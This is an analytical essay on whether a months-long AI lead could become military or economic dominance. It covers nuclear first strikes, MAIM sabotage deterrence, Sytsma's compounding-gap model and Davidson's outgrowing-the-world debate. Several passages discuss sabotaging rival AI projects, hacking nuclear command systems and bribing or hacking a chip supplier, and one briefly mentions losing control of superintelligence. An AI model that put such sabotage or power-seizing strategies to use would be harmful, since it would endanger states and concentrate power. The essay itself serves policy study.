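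American planners did not expect atomic bombs to win a war quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that they saw atomic weapons as a stronger form of the bombing they had used against Germany and Japan. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The United States did not have enough bombs for even one per city until the second half of 1948, about a year before its atomic monopoly ended.

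Some American officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. In 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change. The proposal never became policy, and Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

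The United States also tried to use its lead to negotiate. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal. The Soviet Union objected to the inspections and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks stalled. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

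American officials also didn't know how long their lead would last. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. A government that overestimates how long its lead will last may see no need to use it quickly.

The US nuclear monopoly after 1945 is good evidence that a lead in a technology can last for years before it becomes a lead in usable weapons. This applies to AI-designed drones and missiles, which also need factories, but not to hacking. Unlike the bomb, AI might also speed up research on the next weapon. But domination should be harder now in one respect, because an AI leader's main rivals have hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads. Truman's government thought a war would be wrong and too damaging even against a rival that had none. A more aggressive government might have chosen war in 1948, but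 it would still have been limited to about 50 bombs.

### Why a disarming first strike is hard

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They made the case in *Foreign Affairs* and then in a November 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Even a much stronger rival has limited power to coerce a state that has this capability. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital.

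To escape that limit, the leading state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down whatever survived. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) summarises their view that even a 95% effective strike would not make the attacker safe. China has roughly 600 warheads, so it would keep about 30. A near-perfect strike is also very hard to achieve against many targets at once. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 missile launchers, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

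Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Radar barely works through seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but covering the oceans would take enormous numbers of sensors and underwater drones. The defender could jam them or play recordings of submarines as decoys. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

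Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because it can search satellite images much faster than people can and narrow the area to bomb. But a defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster. These countermeasures are fairly cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's, so a state that is behind in AI could protect itself long before it caught up.

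A missile defence system would have less than half an hour to tell warheads from decoys and hit hundreds of objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and interceptors, but the system would still take years to build. Rivals would notice it being built and could add decoys or find other ways to deliver their weapons, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

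Hacking the rival's command network is the most plausible quick way to prevent nuclear retaliation. It might delay the order to retaliate while the attacker looked for the submarines and trucks that carry the rival's missiles. However, nuclear states use several networks with different software, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders had died.

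An attacker can't rehearse any of this on the real targets, because testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on the simulated Zero Energy network, but a rival's nuclear command system is too secret for an outsider to simulate faithfully.

Some strategists reject the idea that a first strike has to be nearly perfect. They point out that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and the American government has long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying as many enemy weapons as it can. If AI made those weapons much easier to destroy, American threats might become more credible, and the United States could coerce a rival without being able to disarm it completely. But a president would still have to be willing to lose two cities, and the rival would probably doubt that unless something vital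 was at stake.

### What very fast progress could change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that their argument is weaker if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Slow adaptation has left states vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it could never be sure of destroying them all.

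An opening created by AI might also be hard to notice. Russia would see the United States building thousands of interceptors, but might not know if a better model had started finding its missile trucks in satellite images the Americans already collected. The American armed forces would still have to test the system and change their plans, and the president would have to trust it enough to risk the country's safety on it. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that improves deception and so preserves deterrence.

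Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles to a first strike are mostly financial. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, and lasers can find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space could stop missiles that survived the strike. Pimpale expects AI could make such projects about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering. A rival without equally good AI could not then afford to keep up. More accurate missiles could also use much smaller warheads, which might cut the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

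The tenfold saving looks optimistic. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 50% to 70% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 30% to 50% of their original costs. To reach a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become 70% to 80% cheaper. Some of that could come from cheaper components, since their prices include engineering costs that AI could also reduce.

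Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defence. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving would only make their costs equal. Pimpale's example of affordable defence uses interceptors that cost $100,000, a hundredfold saving. Whatever the price, building and launching everything would take the leader far more than a few months.

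### Why a rival might attack first

If the leading state needs years to build new weapons, its rivals have years to respond. They can expand their arsenals, hide their weapons better, put their forces on higher alert or steal the leading state's AI model. They can also attack the AI project before it is finished.

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why a declining state might attack even when both sides would prefer a deal. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. They call this a *commitment problem*.

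Suppose two states are competing over something worth *V*, and each expects a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The declining state's chance is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ after the balance shifts. Fighting now costs it *c*. If it waits, the most that the rising state can hand over before the shift is *b*. The declining state expects *p*₁*V* − *c* from fighting and at most *p*₂*V* + *b* from waiting, so it does better to fight when

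(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *b* + *c*.

Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100. The declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 10%, and the rising state can hand over at most 5 in the meantime. The declining state then gains by attacking now if the war would do it less than 35 worth of damage. The rising state might promise it half the prize permanently, but the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

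War between nuclear powers would be enormously destructive, which is a strong reason not to start one. Secretly sabotaging a data centre is far less dangerous for the state that does it, so a state that would never risk war might still try sabotage.

How a trailing state responds to a rival's short lead depends on how fast it thinks the leader can act. If it expects to catch up before the leader can do anything permanent, it can wait. If it believes the leader could disarm it in three months, it has to act before then, perhaps without knowing what the leader's AI can do. The claim that a lead of a few months is decisive could therefore provoke an attack even if it is false.

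### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence to provoke sabotage from its rivals, and if every state knows this, none should try. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

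"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a ladder of increasingly serious attacks on a rival's AI project. A state would start by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to damage training runs secretly, and later attack the cooling or power supply openly. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the leading AI powers already deter one another with the threat of such attacks, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). To keep it stable, they want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

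Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. This requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is harder than detecting a nuclear test. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other from outside, and much of the progress may come from better algorithms on the same chips. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, since a sufficiently capable AI may already exist by the time the lead looks overwhelming. States would therefore have to act on weak evidence, and some would attack projects that posed no threat.

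When a lead is short, sabotage can reverse it. If a follower four months behind delayed the leader's AI project by six months, about as long as Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme, the follower would end up two months ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage its rival. Unless fear of retaliation deters both sides, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could become a series of attacks that repeatedly reverse the lead.

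Sabotage could also escalate. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also run services for banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so its owner might treat an attack on it as an attack on the country. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could agree in advance on how to interpret such attacks. Such an agreement would help in a slow-moving crisis, but leaders may not keep to it if they believe they have only weeks to act.

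### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a similar threat but recommend an international agreement. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A race would then be extremely dangerous for the United States, because its rivals would have a strong reason to attack its project. If the United States built superintelligence anyway, it might lose control of a system able to defeat the world's armies. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

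They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres. Or the rival might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to be careful.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if it believed that the other would too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better when *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

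The result depends heavily on how bad winning alone would be. If a government thinks sole possession of superintelligence is worth 12 instead of 2, it does better to race whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government might value it that highly if it was confident that it could control its AI and defend its data centres. An ambitious leader might even see the concentration of power at home as a benefit.

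Aschenbrenner objects that an arms-control agreement would be unstable if a few months' lead were decisive, because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. Katzke and Futerman would answer that neither side wants to break it if winning is so dangerous, and that inspectors could see the data centres. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This claim is much less convincing in 2026, when the companies with the most capable unreleased models train them for commercial use. Inspectors might see every data centre and still not know what the models there can do.

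### How long coercion and conquest would take

Winter-Levy and Lalwani disagree with Pimpale about whether deterrence will last, but they all describe military projects that take years. The times below are rough estimates for a major power that already has strong armed forces, based on those projects and on past wars.

| Aim | What the leader must do once it has the AI | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
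| Steal secrets or sabotage a rival's AI project | Choose targets and break in | Days to months |
| Force a limited concession | Make a threat that the rival believes | Weeks to months |
| Defeat a state that has no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally | Move existing forces and fight | Months, or years if it needs new weapons |
| Disarm a major nuclear power | Find nearly every weapon, build defences and be sure they work | Years, unless AI produces a breakthrough that nobody has foreseen |

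Coercion is quicker than conquest, but a hacking advantage is hard to use for coercion. A state that proves it can break into a rival's power grid gives the rival a chance to find and fix the flaw, whereas the United States could demonstrate an atomic bomb without making the next one less effective. The rival may also stall if it expects to catch up in a few months, or make concessions it can reverse later. A short lead is most useful for forcing concessions that are hard to reverse, such as giving up territory or dismantling weapons, but those are also the concessions a nuclear power is most likely to resist.

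A leader might instead use its first months to sabotage its rivals' AI projects, gaining time for slower plans. To extend a four-month lead to three years, it would have to delay a rival by 32 months. If each operation caused a six-month delay, as Stuxnet did in Iran, the leader would need six successes against a nuclear power that would watch for more attacks once it discovered one.

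## How a temporary lead could compound into economic dominance

A country might also dominate its rivals without attacking them, by becoming far richer. That would take years, so a lead of a few months would be enough only if it started a process that continued after rivals had built equally good AI.

### What a short lag is worth by itself

If a country grows the same way as the leader but four months later, the leader is richer by four months of growth, which is usually very little. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, lists forecasts that AI will raise GDP by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years, if it replaces only some human work. Even 45% over ten years is 3.8% a year, which would make the leader about 1.2% richer than a country four months behind.

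When economies grow faster, the same lag creates a larger income gap. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay about AI and poor countries, describes a scenario in which machines take over nearly all work in the richest economies within 15 years, and those economies are by then growing 18% a year. Developing countries adopt the machines ten years late, and their average income ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. But at 18% a year, a four-month lead makes the leader less than 6% richer than a country that is otherwise equal. To be 100 times richer than a country four months behind, the leader's economy would have to double every 18 days.

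So a short lag that stays the same length brings little economic power. The lag has to grow.

### Three gaps that feed one another

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND Corporation report, models how a temporary lead could compound into economic dominance. Sytsma adapts Bostrom's term and defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that feedback within the economy keeps widening, so that the follower can't catch up soon enough to matter. Because the definition concerns how the gap changes over time, a leader could have this advantage while its income was still close to its rival's.

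The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Both have ordinary capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a person can. Sytsma tracks four gaps between them:

- *x*, the technology gap, is how much more the leader produces with the same amount of labour, human or AI.
- *z*, the deployment gap, is how much more the leader's AI adds to its workforce.
- *h*, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.
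- *y*, the income gap, is how much richer the leader is per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in *x* = *λx* · *x* + *β* · *z*

change in *z* = *λz* · *z* + *ρ* · *x*

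change in *h* = *λh* · *h* + *μ* · *y*

| Symbol | What it measures | Values Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| *λx* | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if the follower copies, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | How quickly the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λh* | How quickly the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
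| *β* | How much the leader's technology improves from using AI more widely | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases the leader's use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much extra income increases the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap *y* is *x* + *z*. If they respond slowly, only 70% of that sum appears in income at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds up ordinary capital.

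Hardware becomes scarce when the leader wants to use more AI than it can run (*z* > *h*). The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, so *h* replaces *z* in the equation for technology. The shortage also slows the growth of the deployment gap by *τ* · (*z* − *h*), where *τ* is the severity of the bottleneck (0.1 to 0.9).

The race begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware at rates between 0 and 1 a year. Those advantages then fade, and the equations determine how the race continues. At a rate of 0.5, a three-month head start puts the leader about 13% ahead in all three areas. This lead is broader than that of a company whose model is three months ahead of its rivals', because that company may have no more chips than they do.

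### When a lead grows without an intelligence explosion

If *λx* is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, as in a software intelligence explosion. Even if *λx*, *λz* and *λh* are all negative, so that each gap would close on its own, the lead can still grow if the gaps widen one another faster than the follower closes them.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader somehow holds its deployment gap at 1. Its technology gap rises until the follower copies as fast as the leader learns, which happens when *x* reaches *β*/|*λx*|. A technology gap of that size can support a deployment gap of *βρ*/(*λx* · *λz*). If this is more than 1, the leader ends up with a larger deployment gap than it started with, and the process repeats. The lead therefore grows when

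*βρ* > *λx* · *λz*.

Customers use the leader's AI, the leader improves it by learning from how they use it, and the improved AI attracts more use. Sytsma calls this loop the *development flywheel*.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment instead. Better technology makes the leader richer, it spends some of the money on chips and data centres, and it learns from the additional AI it can then run. The same reasoning, with fast investment, gives

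*βμ* > *λx* · (*λh* + *μ*).

A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader. It slows both blocs, but the richer one can buy its way out sooner.

In three of Sytsma's hypothetical cases, the follower catches up at the same rate in technology, deployment and hardware, so *λx*, *λz* and *λh* are equal.

| Case | *λx*, *λz*, *λh* | *β* | *ρ* | *μ* | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
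| Flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 > 0.04: grows | 0.09 > 0.02: grows |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225: grows | 0.01 < 0.015: shrinks |
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06: shrinks |

The feedback loop still widens the gaps when hardware is scarce, but much more slowly. The equations imply that the gaps double about once a year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years without it. In the scaling-wall case, where AI progress runs into limits, the gaps halve every three or four years.

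Whether the gap stays stable depends entirely on hardware. The lead would grow if chips were plentiful and shrink if they were too scarce, though it would take about 32 years to halve.

The flywheel case requires a lot of learning from use. With *β* at 0.9, a leader using twice as much AI as its rival would pull ahead in technology by about 87% in a year from that experience alone, before subtracting whatever the rival copied. With *β* at 0.2, as in the stable-gap case, it would pull ahead by about 15%. Sytsma acknowledges there is no empirical basis for choosing *β* or *ρ*.

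### What the simulations found

Because many of the values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values, 500 times for each combination of head start and investment speed. The table shows how many runs converged, meaning the lead eventually disappears, and how many reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

| Head start | Converged, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
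|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Most of those leaders had gained little, since their income after 20 years averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's.

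A head start eight times as long hardly changes the share of runs that converge, because the *λ*s, *β*, *ρ* and *μ* determine whether the gaps grow or shrink, and the head start only sets their initial size. If the gaps double every three years, a leader that starts with half the advantage reaches the same position three years later. A lead of three months is therefore enough if the feedback is strong, but even two years is too short if it is weak.

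That conclusion assumes that the leader never has bad luck and the follower never makes a surprise breakthrough. In the model, even a one-day lead would therefore grow forever once the feedback was strong enough. But the lead among the top AI companies often changes hands, and a small lead is the easiest to lose before it compounds.

Even when a lead compounds, it takes years. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *λx*. They took about ten years on average. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that the fastest run took about three years and the runs without self-reinforcing technology typically took about 14.5.

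Investment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the flywheel alone drove two. The flywheel's condition is easy to satisfy within Sytsma's ranges, because *βρ* averages 0.25 and *λx* · *λz* never exceeds 0.108 when both are negative. But a leader that spreads its AI quickly soon runs short of chips, and its progress then depends on how much hardware it can buy.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

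The table's 46% figure depends on how often the model assumes that a technology gap is self-reinforcing, so it is not the real-world chance that a three-month lead makes a country 100 times richer than its rival. Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs made that assumption. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold economic gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest. Someone who accepts everything else in the model but sees only a 10% chance of self-reinforcing progress would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

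The upper limit of 0.50 is also debatable. Drawing on Eth and Davidson's work, Sytsma supposes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, which adds about 4.2 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of that half survives copying, leaving about 0.53. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the gap widens at a constant rate, whereas *λx* makes it widen in proportion to its current size. The two rates are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

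Other assumptions make dominance easier in the model than it would be in reality. The model assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly. Sytsma shows that if people remain important to production, additional AI adds less to output and the feedback weakens, although a decisive advantage is still possible. The model's values also stay constant for 20 years. If followers copied faster as the gap grew, the lead might stop growing at some large but limited size. The follower has no allies, and neither bloc has voters, courts or rulers who might react.

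### Which way the technology gap is moving

Evidence about the sign of *λx* matters more than the total number of runs, because most of the 100-fold gaps come from runs where *λx* is positive. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the technology gap will close. Each increase in computing power improves a model less than the previous increase did, so a developer with a fixed budget should eventually get almost as good a model as a company whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

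Their follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), explains that this result depends on measures with a limit, such as test scores, which can't exceed 100%. The leader reaches the limit first, then the follower catches up. Income has no such limit. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, so two models with nearly equal scores could earn very different amounts if customers pay for long jobs.

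Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes something close to Sytsma's hardware loop. A company with more chips can run more experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months this way. The company has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The paper also cites an estimate that the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American export controls are partly responsible for this projected decline, so it is poor evidence that income alone widens the hardware gap.

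In a different simulation, from *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), China may narrow the gap with the United States or even overtake it once AI agents produce things independently, because output then depends on how many agents a country has and how capable they are. The United States stays ahead as long as AI mainly helps human workers. China's gains depend on its agents multiplying rapidly, which would be difficult with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

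### What late intervention achieves

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could escape after falling well behind. For each run that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma went back to when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's and changed some of the values from then on. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold gap is already about a third of the way to a 100-fold gap.

The more effective policy, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more capacity. In the model, this weakens learning from use, reduces investment in hardware, worsens shortages, and lowers both *λx* and *λh*. The strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5% of the runs with it. It lowers *λx* by just 0.06, so the technology gap of a leader in an intelligence explosion usually remains self-reinforcing.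 When the policy failed in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years.

A milder policy is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. Even its strong version prevented fewer than 1% of the 100-fold gaps that involved self-reinforcing technology, and it prevented 19.3% of the other 100-fold gaps.

Strong denial worked better when the follower began earlier, preventing about a quarter of the explosion cases if it started while the gap was still small. But the follower would then have to act before it was clear that the gap would keep growing. It is also unclear how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader anything. The bloc would need to control something the leader could not easily make or buy elsewhere, such as a critical stage of chip production.

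### Whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

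where *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. A country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country has 60% of world output, another has 40%, and they do not trade. By the time the smaller country's output has grown two and a half times, the larger one's has grown tenfold and makes up 86% of the total. Growth would have to hit physical limits eventually, but perhaps only after the smaller country had become economically irrelevant.

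Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with one another grow like a single economy. If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely with one another, the other 75% outgrows it. A country acting alone therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's own share to about 70%, judging by how much Britain's share grew during the industrial revolution, though Britain's growth took many decades.

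No country can make everything it needs. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country that expected to double its economy every year might accept that loss, since it would recover quickly.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. The leader has to invent things that other countries can copy, and its own companies will want to sell to them. American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales now to gain a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, though a small group that had seized the government in a coup might be.

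In the discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo applied his earlier point about slow human spies to engineers who copy products. He argued that if the leader's economy moves 100 times faster than usual, and German engineers take months to understand a new robot, the robot will be obsolete by the time they finish. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, either their own or the leader's. Kokotajlo thought AI six months behind would be of little use in the middle of an intelligence explosion. With a six-month lead, he thought, even a country as small as Israel might outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

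Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo is about how fast factories can grow. Davidson expects the burst of software progress to end, after which the followers' AI becomes about as good as the leader's. If building the new robot economy still takes many years, the followers have time to catch up in industry too. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time the followers' AI catches up. A six-month lead in AI is decisive only if factories can grow enormously within about six months.

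### Whether a company could do it

A company could coordinate more easily than a country, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its machines would have to double every month to exceed the $400 trillion total, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. With four months, they would have to double every two weeks. Davidson estimates that machines would double about once a year just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would have $1.26 trillion after four months.

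He later decided that this calculation was too pessimistic about the company's chances. He thought it should start when the intelligence explosion ends, because by then the company's AI would be better at designing machines and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He still thought the company would probably fail.

Other companies could also wait out a short lead. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with a rival that had caught up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader might hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in its employees' heads, and that replacing it would take many months. He thought the leading AI company's best chance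 was to sabotage its rivals, so that ASML couldn't wait for one to catch up.

### Why economic dominance is not yet political control

Sytsma's 100-fold gap is in income. Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political dominance, because that depends on institutions, deterrence and what the leader chooses to do.

Nuclear deterrence is the main obstacle to one state dominating others. When Sam Winter-Levy raised this, Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked it. He thought a country with such a large economic advantage would eventually have technology good enough to disarm its rivals, but that would be a further project after years of exceptional growth.

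Income gaps between blocs also don't show who controls the money. If robots owned by an American company work in Germany, the German government can tax them or take them over, unless the company can stop it. At home, a company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to persuade its own government not to break it up. Davidson imagines it lobbying, fighting antitrust cases in court and making officials dependent on its services. The company would have to keep succeeding at this for years, even after its rivals had caught up in AI.

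An economic lead can bring political influence well before it amounts to dominance, because customers may make concessions to avoid losing their supply. That influence may last only until customers find another supplier, as China discovered after it cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010.

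## Keeping power after rivals catch up

Whether power gained during an AI lead lasts after rivals catch up depends on whether keeping it requires better AI than theirs. A company that influences governments because it has the best model loses that influence when they can buy an equally good one elsewhere. But a president who used the same model to help pack the constitutional court keeps those judges even after anyone can download the model. Control of an army, the electoral rules or the supply of chips can also outlast the lead that produced it.

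A leader whose power depends on staying ahead can try to prolong the lead, or can exchange it for power that doesn't need one.

### How far a leader could stretch its lead

Gan's model, in which a follower moves faster the more there is to copy, gives an idea of how much a leader gains by making copying harder. Suppose the follower has settled four months behind a leader that advances steadily, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress, as in Gan's main example. If the leader blocks a share *b* of that diffusion, its lead *L*, in months, changes each month by

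0.81 − 0.2 × (1 − *b*) × *L*.

The leader would gain 0.81 if the follower had only its own research, and the rest is what the follower recovers by copying.

| Share of diffusion blocked | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| Half | 5.8 months |
| 90% | 11.5 months |
| All | 21 months |

Blocking half of the diffusion adds less than two months to the lead, because a follower that falls further behind has more left to copy. The lead grows substantially only when almost all diffusion is blocked. The 81% figure is inferred from assumed numbers. A follower that could no longer copy would probably do more of its own research, so even 21 months may be an overestimate.

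Blocking diffusion also does little against a close competitor. If a rival two weeks behind did 90% of its own research, completely cutting off the other 10% would delay it by less than two days. A company can hope to extend its lead over open models much more than its lead over another top laboratory.

### What a company can do by itself

The quickest step is to withhold a model. This prevents rivals from distilling it, but the company gives up income and rivals can still make the same discoveries. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and by September anyone could download a model that built complete attacks on its own.

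Blocking distillation would let a company keep selling access to its models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A company can close these accounts as soon as it identifies them, but the laboratories can open others and keep the answers they already have. Anthropic therefore wants a law stating that the practice is illegal and easier information sharing about it among American laboratories. By May 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Anthropic expects such measures to lengthen the American lead considerably, but it does not separately estimate the effect of blocking distillation.

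Distillation cannot explain everything Chinese laboratories have achieved. In January 2025 Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering and took no position on whether the company had distilled American models. He judged the performance of its V3 model to be close to that of American models seven to ten months older.

Buying up chips is slower. Even a company with a quarter of the world's AI computing power could barely increase its share in four months. Renting chips that are already running is faster than buying them and also keeps them from competitors, but the owners can refuse to rent them out or take them back when the contract ends.

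### What takes a government

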